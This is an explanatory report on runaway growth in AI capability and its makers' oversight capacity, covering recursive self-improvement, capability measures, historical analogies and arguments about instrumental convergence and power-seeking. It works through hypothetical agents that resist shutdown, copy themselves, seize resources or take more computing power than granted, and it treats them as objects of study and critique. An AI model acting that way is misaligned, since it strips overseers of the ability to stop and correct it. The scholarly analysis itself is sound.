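# Runaway growth in AI capability and the limits of human management

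## What does it mean for an AI's capability to outgrow its makers?

Runaway growth in artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that an AI system, or a series of systems that each help build the next, could keep gaining capability until its makers can no longer manage it. A system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Since the 1960s, people have argued about whether such growth is possible, how fast it would be, and whether anyone could keep it under control.

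*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, is the best-known early statement of this idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it. Since they managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, it could design something better than itself, and each successor could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

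The "and so on" is only implicit in Good's text, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but the argument requires each machine to be better than the last by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Economists tend to doubt that the relationship is so regular. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in particular to Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the one before, or if some other input runs short.

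Good also answered people who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when human brains are easier to make the usual way. He agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, so human level was not a natural place to stop.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Others often leave out this condition when they quote him. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of how writers have used the terms of this debate, ends Good's sentence at "need ever make", and Ord's quotation stops one sentence earlier. The condition is odd because it makes control depend on the cooperation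 of the machine people want to control, and the passage gives no reason to expect that cooperation. Good was also unsure whether such a machine would help or harm the world. He put its value to the world far above that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain".

### Growing, accelerating and escaping oversight

Discussions that start from Good tend to conflate three claims: that capability keeps growing, that the growth accelerates, and that capability passes the makers' oversight capacity. Oversight capacity is the capability level of the most capable system that the makers can still understand, check, correct and stop. At least in an idealised example, it can therefore be placed on the same scale as the system's own capability.

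Suppose a company's model scores 100 on a scale of capability, and its staff and checking tools can handle models scoring up to 120. If the model improves by 10 per cent every year, its percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is not accelerating. If the yearly gains are instead 10, 20 and 30 per cent, growth accelerates, and the model reaches 110, 132 and then about 172. But if the company's oversight capacity improves by 30 per cent a year over the same period, it rises from 120 to 156, 203 and 264, moving further ahead of the model each year.

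The last claim can also hold without the one about acceleration. If oversight capacity stays at 120 and the model's capability returns to growing at a steady 10 per cent a year, capability reaches 121 after two years, just above what oversight can handle.

Ord gives a less artificial version of the same point. Suppose AI research sped up tenfold and stayed at that pace, so that progress followed the same curve ten times as fast. Companies and governments would face a decade's worth of progress every year, and Ord thinks this alone could create many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

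Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is driving the acceleration, because a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. This acceleration need not last forever, since the conditions that produce it can weaken as capability rises.

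A system can also outgrow its intended scale, which is the level of capability and scope of action for which its makers designed it and its safeguards. This is a lower threshold than outgrowing their capacity for oversight. For example, an assistant meant for one-hour programming tasks has outgrown its intended scale if it turns out to manage week-long projects. If its makers can still follow the work and switch it off, it has not outgrown them, but its safeguards may suit it badly because they were designed for a weaker system.

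### What grows, and who wants it to

"The AI is growing" can describe different events. A single agent may gain resources, such as computing power, money or access to other people's systems, without becoming more capable. The number of copies at work may rise. Or successive models may become more capable, as in Good's chain of designers.

Unlike a human worker, an AI model can be copied. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. So a company that has trained one automated researcher already owns the hardware to run many copies of it, and more efficient software would let it run even more. Ord argues that several recent economic models of an "intelligence explosion" really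 describe this growth in the number of copies. They track how much AI labour a fixed stock of computers can supply, so he prefers to call the result a labour explosion. He treats those models as something like a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

These are different problems for the people in charge. A thousand copies of a model produce more work than a small team can read, even if any competent engineer could check it. A single new model may be beyond the team's understanding even if it produces very little. An agent that has gained wide access may be the only copy and not especially clever, but its mistakes reach further and it is harder to stop.

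It also matters whether the makers or the machine itself is seeking the growth. In his paper, Good recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro went further and argued that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself.

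Capability can rise without any of that. A company trains a stronger successor because it expects to profit from it, and the present model may have no stake in the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that a company with a model better than its own top researchers would have a tremendous incentive to automate its research. The two sources of growth can mix, as when makers tell an agent to improve a training program and the agent takes more computing power than anyone granted it. Makers can decide to stop growth that they chose themselves, although competition may make that expensive, but they have to detect growth that an agent seeks on its own account before they can decide whether to stop it.

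### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate is constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date in the model, though real growth may not. The figures below are invented, and every row starts at 1.

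| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Singular | first doubling takes two years, each later one half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

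Singular growth looks unimpressive for most of its course. After three years it has only caught up with the linear row. A day before the end of year four it reaches about 1,460, and at the end of that year it has no finite value. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to do this. People who use such models expect them to fit for a while and then fail when some limit missing from the equation takes effect.

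He also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. If the gains of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the company example kept rising in the same steps, growth would be super-exponential but finite at every date. Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date could begin with similar figures. The difference lies in the growth equations, and no short run of measurements can show which case applies.

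### Measuring capability

All these shapes depend on measuring capability with a number, but capability has no natural scale. Ord illustrates this with chess. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of playing strength, so the same history of chess programs shows roughly linear progress in Elo points and exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On a logarithmic scale, the table's exponential row becomes a straight line, and its super-exponential row no longer outruns every exponential. Only the singular row keeps its defining property, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm. A claim that AI progress is exponential or faster is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

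METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, proposed one widely discussed measure of capability, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks a stricter 80 per cent version. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can run unattended for two hours.

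The measure is appealing because it uses a familiar unit, but METR (2026) lists serious limits. The error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Ord also worries that a system could reach an infinite time horizon, which would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, while lacking creativity or the ability to go on learning.

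The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Combining them is difficult because developers do not run every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch's account of the method, the calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder tests. Epoch concedes that an ECI value is abstract on its own. It becomes concrete only through the benchmark scores predicted from it.

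Any single number also hides differences between kinds of capability. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, useful for finding better AI algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, so a model might get much better at improving AI software but remain mediocre at most other work.

### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

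Most people now call Good's process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they use the term to mean different things. In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham find that people generally agree only that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The note lists Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy among those who apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

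People can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun even when they agree on every fact. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". In a newsletter, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, where a system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, where AI companies' productivity compounds.

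An older meaning of recursive self-improvement is narrower still. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had in mind a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A company with a hundred thousand automated researchers training a new model would not meet that definition. Lermen has a point that the distinction has consequences, since an agent that edits itself needs no one to order a new training run. But the wider usage is now more common, and most of the recent evidence concerns automated research.

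Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term and define narrower ones. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs, which is true of most technologies. R&D automatability means that AI alone can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. They treat self-sustaining acceleration separately, since full automation of research does not guarantee it. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

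Few other accounts of an intelligence explosion require infinite growth. In Chalmers's version, AI goes from exceeding human intelligence to being as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a large but finite gain. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, asked about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years as AI takes over most research and development. Someone could reasonably think that the explosion described in the survey is likely and that an infinite one is impossible.

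From here on, RSI means AI systems contributing to the improvement of AI systems, whatever share of the work humans do and whether the gains compound or die out. Ord also uses this inclusive sense. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own work on AI, and it can stop well short of infinity. This report uses "singular growth" for what Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.

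## What do stories and physical processes of runaway growth tell us about AI?

Writers often explain runaway growth in AI by comparing it with something more familiar, such as a clay servant, an enchanted broom, a nuclear reactor or a tumour. The comparisons differ in what grows and what stops it, so they suggest different worries about AI.

### The golem of Chełm

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human figure, usually of clay, that a learned man brings to life with holy names. The best-known golem comes from Prague, but the one that would not stop growing comes from Chełm, in eastern Poland. Its supposed maker, Rabbi Elijah, was a real scholar who died in 1583.

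An anonymous Polish kabbalist, a student of Jewish mysticism, recorded what may be the earliest version of the story of Rabbi Elijah's golem, in a manuscript that some accounts date to 1630 and others to a century later. He had heard that the golem did hard work for a long time with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", hanging from its neck. When the rabbi removed the word "for a certain reason", the golem turned to dust. The passage does not give the reason or mention growth, though modern retellings sometimes say the rabbi removed the word because the golem was growing.

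A 1674 letter by the Christian writer Christoph Arnold, translated in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*, explicitly describes the golem's growth. Arnold had heard that Polish Jews made clay men who could not speak but understood orders, did the housework and were not allowed out of the house. Such a golem starts very small and grows every day until it is larger than anyone in the household. To stop it, its makers rub out the letter aleph at the start of *emet* on its forehead, which leaves *met*, "dead", and the golem collapses into clay. But Elijah's golem grew so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his shoes and erased the letter when it bent down, but the falling clay crushed him.

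Elijah's descendants told a milder story. *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (Leiman, 2007) translates the version that Rabbi Jacob Emden heard from his father and wrote down in the eighteenth century. Elijah saw the golem growing larger and larger and feared that it would destroy the universe. He pulled the holy name from its forehead and it returned to dust, but it scarred his face as he did so.

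The off-switch works in all of these versions, but it becomes harder to reach and more dangerous to use as the golem grows. While the golem is small, its maker can stop it with one movement of the hand. Later he has to use a trick, and he is injured or killed. The rabbi's reach corresponds to oversight capacity. Because it stays fixed, even steady growth of an inch a day would eventually put the off-switch beyond it.

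The legend doesn't say why anyone would put off destroying a golem, but its history suggests an explanation. Medieval mystics made golems as a symbolic rite with no practical benefit, according to *Golem*, an encyclopaedia article by the historian Gershom Scholem in the Jewish Virtual Library. They walked around the figure reciting combinations of letters, and undid the work by walking the other way and reciting the letters in reverse. In *Golems and God*, the historian Moshe Idel finds no emphasis on practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth century. The dangerous golem is therefore also useful, and a household that relies on it as a servant has a reason to delay destroying it.

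The legend is an incomplete picture of AI because it doesn't explain why the golem grows. The golem gets bigger without materials or anyone's permission, whereas an AI developer needs chips, electricity and people who decide to train the next model. The golem also gets bigger and stronger without becoming cleverer. In several of the sources that Jewish Virtual Library describes, it has no intellectual soul, and Elijah's trick depends on its bending down without suspecting anything. A more capable AI system might recognize such a trick, so the legend may understate the difficulty of stopping one. But it may also overstate the difficulty, since shutting down a more capable program doesn't necessarily do more harm than shutting down a weaker one.

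### Wiener's machines and the sorcerer's apprentice

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964 after his death, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener used stories of this kind to think about machines that learn. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His golem is the one from Prague. Storytellers had moved the legend there from Chełm, apparently in the second half of the eighteenth century, and attached it to Rabbi Judah Loew. Leiman finds no sign that Elijah, the rabbi of the Chełm legend, ever visited Prague.

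Wiener is more concerned with the danger of literal obedience than with growth. Magic in the old tales, he writes, "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener expects learning machines to behave in much the same way. If military planners train a machine to win a war game under a conventional definition of victory, it will pursue that victory even if their own side is exterminated, unless the definition includes survival.

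Wiener connects this to timing, which brings his argument closer to the story of the golem of Chełm. People usually get what they want by checking their progress as they go, so they can turn back before it is too late. They lose that chance if they build the checking into a machine that no one can inspect until it has finished. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) describes his related worry that people could be too slow to control a fast machine. He also thought that fail-safe devices, such as a pump that empties instead of exploding when it breaks, help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. The aleph on the golem's forehead is not even fail-safe, since it does nothing until somebody notices the danger and acts.

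Goethe's 1797 ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is another of Wiener's examples. The apprentice, left alone, enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom keeps going after the tub is full, and he has forgotten the word that stops it. Wiener's summary then skips to the master's return, but in the poem the apprentice first splits the broom with an axe. Both halves get up and carry water, so the flood comes in twice as fast.

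This growth differs from the golem's because the number of servants doubles while their ability stays the same. Each half of the broom can still only fetch water. The master stops both halves with a few words, which the apprentice he had left in charge could not do. The story therefore fits Ord's labour explosion, in which copies of a model multiply, better than it fits a successor that its makers no longer understand.

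The analogy is loose even for copies. The apprentice gets his second broom by accident, but a company chooses how many copies to run and pays for the hardware. Many copies can also divide a job and finish something that one could not, so number and ability are harder to separate than in the poem. Wiener called the sorcerer's return a *deus ex machina*, a rescue from outside the plot, and preferred *The Monkey's Paw* because it follows the principle to its logical conclusion. His emphasis on literal-mindedness suited the checkers-playing program he was discussing better than it suits a language model, which can often work out what a user meant from a badly worded request.

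### The nuclear chain reaction

Unlike the legends, a nuclear chain reaction has a mechanism that people can measure. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or get absorbed, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is exactly 1 (the critical state), and grows if *k* is above 1.

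How fast the chain reaction grows also depends on the generation time *T*, the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next. After *t* seconds, the number of neutrons has multiplied by *k* raised to the power *t*/*T*. Most neutrons from fission appear almost instantly, and in a typical reactor a generation of these "prompt" neutrons might take 0.0001 seconds. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are "delayed", coming from the decay of fission products on average some 13 seconds later. These raise the average generation time to nearly 0.1 seconds.

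If *k* is 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last. The table shows what happens in one second.

| Generation time | Generations in one second | Calculation | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 seconds | 10,000 | 1.001^10,000 | about 21,900 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1.001^10 | about 1.01 times |

So the same multiplication factor gives either an explosion or a rise of 1 per cent, depending on the generation time. With the longer generation time, the reaction takes more than a minute to double, so an operator has time to push in a control rod. The averaging simplifies the physics a little. If *k* suddenly rose to 1.001, a real reactor's power would first jump by nearly a fifth and then grow slowly. Above a second threshold, when *k* is roughly 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and an operator no longer has time to respond.

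Yudkowsky used this physics in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He retold the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. On 2 December they withdrew the last control rod and *k* reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled about every two minutes. This agrees with the simple formula, which gives a doubling time of about 1,155 generations at that value of *k*, or about 115 seconds if each generation takes 0.1 seconds.

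One lesson he drew was that it is a mistake to infer the speed of a working AI from the speed of AI research. The physicists took years to build the pile, but once they had built it, events in it ran at the speed of nuclear reactions.

The team had added material gradually, yet the pile's behaviour changed completely when *k* crossed 1. Yudkowsky also argued that there would be a similarly huge difference between an AI whose improvements each led to an average of 0.9994 further improvements and one whose improvements each led to 1.0006. In the first case, a single improvement leads to about 1,667 in total on average, counting itself, and then the process stops. In the second, the expected total has no limit. A developer watching steady progress might therefore have little warning of a sudden change.

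But Fermi's team also succeeded in controlling the pile. They had measured smaller piles beforehand and could predict at which layer the full one would go critical. They had control rods ready, and the delayed neutrons gave the team time to use them. For AI, the comparable quantity is the time from one model to the successor it helped build. As long as each successor needs a new training run, that time is much longer than a fraction of a second.

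A more basic difference is that a pile's multiplication factor, *k*, stays constant as long as the pile doesn't change, because all neutrons are equivalent. Software improvements vary in size, and later ones may be harder to find, in which case AI's *k* could start above 1 and fall below it. It could also rise, if better systems are better at finding improvements. With a constant *k* above 1, a chain reaction grows only exponentially, so the analogy alone doesn't support super-exponential growth in AI.

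The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, doubted that a single AI project would cross such a threshold alone. He expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many firms, most of which would adopt one another's advances. On that view, no project is isolated the way a nuclear pile is, so one laboratory is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else, though the whole economy may still speed up.

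### Tumour growth

A tumour grows inside a system that already has controls. Healthy cells divide in response to some signals and stop dividing, or destroy themselves, in response to others. Cancer cells acquire mutations that let them divide without the usual growth signals and despite signals to stop. These mutations spread without design or intent, because cells that divide more leave more descendants.

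A tumour shows that controls can fail because whatever evades them multiplies. The stories leave this out, because in them somebody gives an order and regrets it. If the same happened among AI agents, the ones that kept running and copying themselves would become more common, whether or not they wanted to survive. This would require that agents can copy themselves, that the copies inherit the differences among them, and that there is too little supervision to remove the ones that spread.

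Tumours usually grow more slowly as they get larger. In the 1960s, the biologist Anna Laird found that tumours in mice, rats and rabbits closely followed a curve that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz had devised in 1825 to describe human mortality. On this curve, the percentage growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage in each period. If the rate starts at *a* and decays at rate *b*, the size at time *t* is the starting size multiplied by exp[(*a*/*b*)(1 − e^(−*bt*))], and it levels off at exp(*a*/*b*) times the starting size.

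The figures below compare Gompertz growth with plain exponential growth for an imaginary tumour. Both start with a continuous growth rate of 100 per cent a month (*a* = 1), but the Gompertz rate decays at 10 per cent a month (*b* = 0.1).

| Month | Exponential | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 560 |
| 20 | 485 million | 5,700 |
| Eventual limit | none | 22,000 |

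A doctor could hardly tell the two tumours apart after one month. After ten months, the exponential tumour has reached the size at which the other will eventually stop growing.

A tumour's growth slows because cells in its middle run short of oxygen and nutrients, and more of them stop dividing or die. A tumour without its own blood vessels seldom grows beyond a millimetre or two across. Many tumours get past this limit by releasing substances that make the body grow new vessels into them. So a bottleneck can hold growth back for a long time and then be relieved, and if it is only partly relieved, growth can resume at a slower pace.

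People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible tend to expect a curve like this. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improving systems, including science, run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and in practice progress along a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky accepts that the growth must stop somewhere but expects it to stop far above human ability. The comparison with a tumour can't settle this disagreement, because a tumour's limits come from blood supply and the space inside a body. But it does show that a limit alone is little comfort, since a cancer can kill the patient well before its growth levels off. AI capability could likewise exceed its makers' capacity for oversight long before it reached any ceiling.

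The comparison to cancer is also biased, because it assumes that the growth is a disease. Cancer cells escape the body's controls, but most growth in AI capability so far has come from people who wanted it and paid for it, such as companies that set out to train stronger models.

### Can an analogy be evidence?

Wiener had to defend his own use of analogy. Part of his book describes how one machine can copy another whose inner workings no one knows. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and a set of simple machines with known workings, then multiplies the unknown machine's output by that of each simple machine and averages each product over time. The averages give the proportions in which to combine the simple machines so that they behave like the unknown one. When Wiener compared this with biological reproduction, philosophers and biochemists told him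 that the likeness was purely superficial, since living things copy themselves molecule by molecule from a template.

He agreed that the details were different, but he thought it as dangerous to reject an analogy without showing that it is inconsequential as to assert one on too little evidence. That is fair, and it rules out dismissing the chain reaction analogy merely because software isn't uranium. But whoever proposes the analogy still has to supply evidence for it.

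Yudkowsky himself criticized loose analogies in essays from 2008, arguing that two things alike in one respect need not be alike in another unless the same cause is at work in both. By that test, the Chicago pile is a good analogy for AI only if each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of similar value. Hanson wanted a stricter test, in which people try a new theory on familiar cases, where they can check it, before applying it to something as remote as future AI.

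A physical analogy can still show that something is possible, because its mechanism exists. The Chicago pile shows that slow, steady work can produce a sudden change, and a tumour shows that growth with a limit can be harmful. The golem and the broom can't show that anything is possible, since nobody ever made one, though they help people picture a control that works but is out of reach.

We can't learn from reactors or tumours whether AI development has a mechanism for runaway growth. Fermi knew how close his reactor was to a self-sustaining chain reaction because his team had counted neutrons as they built it. For AI, researchers would need to measure how much each gain in capability speeds up the next one, excluding the effects of extra staff and computing power.

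## Why would an agent go on gaining power after its task is done?

Unlike the golem, an artificial agent might have a reason to keep growing, because more resources and more time to run help with almost any task.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) warns that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro argued that rational systems will want to improve themselves, and he expected advanced systems to have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources as well. A drive here is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, and it doesn't require feelings.

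*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play any more games once somebody switches it off, so by its own scoring, shutdown is a very bad outcome. Better algorithms and more computing power would improve all its later games. Omohundro concluded that without careful design, the robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He also doubted that simple safeguards would stop it, because a robot given an aversion to changing its own code could build a second program to do what it would not do itself.

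The argument assumes an agent that consistently picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Omohundro thought advanced systems would tend to become like this, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies.

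The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in more general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals will nevertheless pursue similar instrumental ones, such as resources and continued operation. The argument has roughly these steps:

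1. An agent chooses actions by how much they help it achieve what it values.
2. For most final goals, in most situations, resources, continued operation and greater ability make success more likely.
3. Pursuing them costs the agent less, by its own values, than it gains.
4. So most such agents will pursue them.

Bostrom himself skips the third step when he states the thesis, and much of the criticism concerns that step. Even supporters allow exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for example, mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

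### One hundred paperclips

In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine converts everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the obvious remedy, asking for a fixed number such as a million, might not work.

Suppose an agent's only goal is for exactly 100 paperclips to exist. It makes them, counts them and is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded. Suppose also that each further check corrects nine out of ten remaining errors.

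| Further checks | Chance of failure | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.009 percentage points |

An agent whose goal is to make 100 paperclips can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded, though each check adds less than the last. If the agent gives up nothing it values by checking, another check is always better than stopping. After a few recounts, the most likely causes of failure are a faulty camera, a thief, or a person who switches the agent off before it can replace a lost paperclip. Locks, backup power and extra computers for estimating these risks would all raise its chance of success a little, so the agent always has a reason to do more, even after it has made all 100.

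A small penalty for effort can make the agent stop checking. If each check counts against the agent as much as a 0.05-point fall in its chance of success, it makes two more checks and stops, because a third would raise that chance by only 0.009 points. A deadline also helps, because an agent that only needs 100 paperclips on a desk at noon has nothing to gain after noon, though it can still go to extremes beforehand. But the penalty has to cover everything the makers care about. A penalty for time alone wouldn't stop the agent from taking over a neighbour's computers to count faster.

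Extreme measures also carry risks. An agent that seizes a warehouse attracts attention, and somebody may destroy the paperclips. A weak agent might therefore do best to count the paperclips twice and avoid notice. But this restraint depends on people being able to stop the agent, so it weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a modest goal that causes less trouble. An agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The goal itself penalizes delay, so the agent doesn't stop to stockpile resources or improve its own mind. But an agent powerful enough to clear traffic out of its way might deliver the milk sooner by doing so.

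### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Examples like these depend on the choice of goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to avoid that by counting goals. Their paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021) uses a standard model, the Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions move it from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. A state's "power" is, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, across many reward functions.

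In a small invented example, an agent can either let its makers switch it off or stay on and settle in room A, B or C. These four outcomes have different rewards, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of these assignments, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. Staying on is optimal more often because it can lead to three of the four outcomes, even though the agent doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

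The theorem generalises this to any reward function, taken together with all the versions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. If the futures one choice keeps open include a matching copy of every future open after the other, then the first choice is at least as good for at least half of the shuffled versions. For an agent that cares enough about the distant future, the comparison depends on how many final states or repeating cycles each choice keeps within reach. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour survival because dying ends the game immediately, while surviving keeps many other outcomes within reach.

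The proof is about this model and relies on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally and know how its world works. The two sets of futures must also match, and chance events can easily prevent that. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, including ones that nobody would choose. In the invented case, a designer who wants an agent that accepts shutdown only needs to pick one of the six reward functions that favour shutdown.

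Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of optimality and proved similar results for decision procedures that reliably choose differently when someone changes their target. These results still describe a collection of possible agents more than any particular one. Participants in a forum exchange involving Jannes Elstner agreed on that limit, though one thought work by Victoria Krakovna came closer to showing that an individual trained agent would seek power.

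### Would an agent pursue what is useful to it?

Gallow begins by distinguishing between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent pursues power likewise depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

He then tests Bostrom's claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but when there are three or more, she is more likely to choose some than others. An act with only one possible outcome is worth exactly as much as Sia values that outcome, which could be a great deal or very little. The value of an act with ten possible outcomes is an average of how much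 she values all ten, so it tends to fall near the middle. The act that leaves less to chance is therefore more likely to be either her favourite or her least favourite. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen.

Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her current desires and to favour acts that give her more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. If anything, improving her own mind leaves more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

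Part of the disagreement with Turner and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Sia can care about the act itself, so if she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may dislike taking a break to seize resources. Turner's model attaches rewards to states, and an agent may be able to reach the same state by several routes.

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that companies train agents for long, difficult jobs in which money, access and computing power usually help, rather than choosing goals at random. I find this reply persuasive within its limits, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek power. The argument then depends on what training produces.

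In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. The first, "Goal Realization", is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, "Goal Pursuit", is that many agents would pursue those things. The third, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad agrees money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the case for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, and that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

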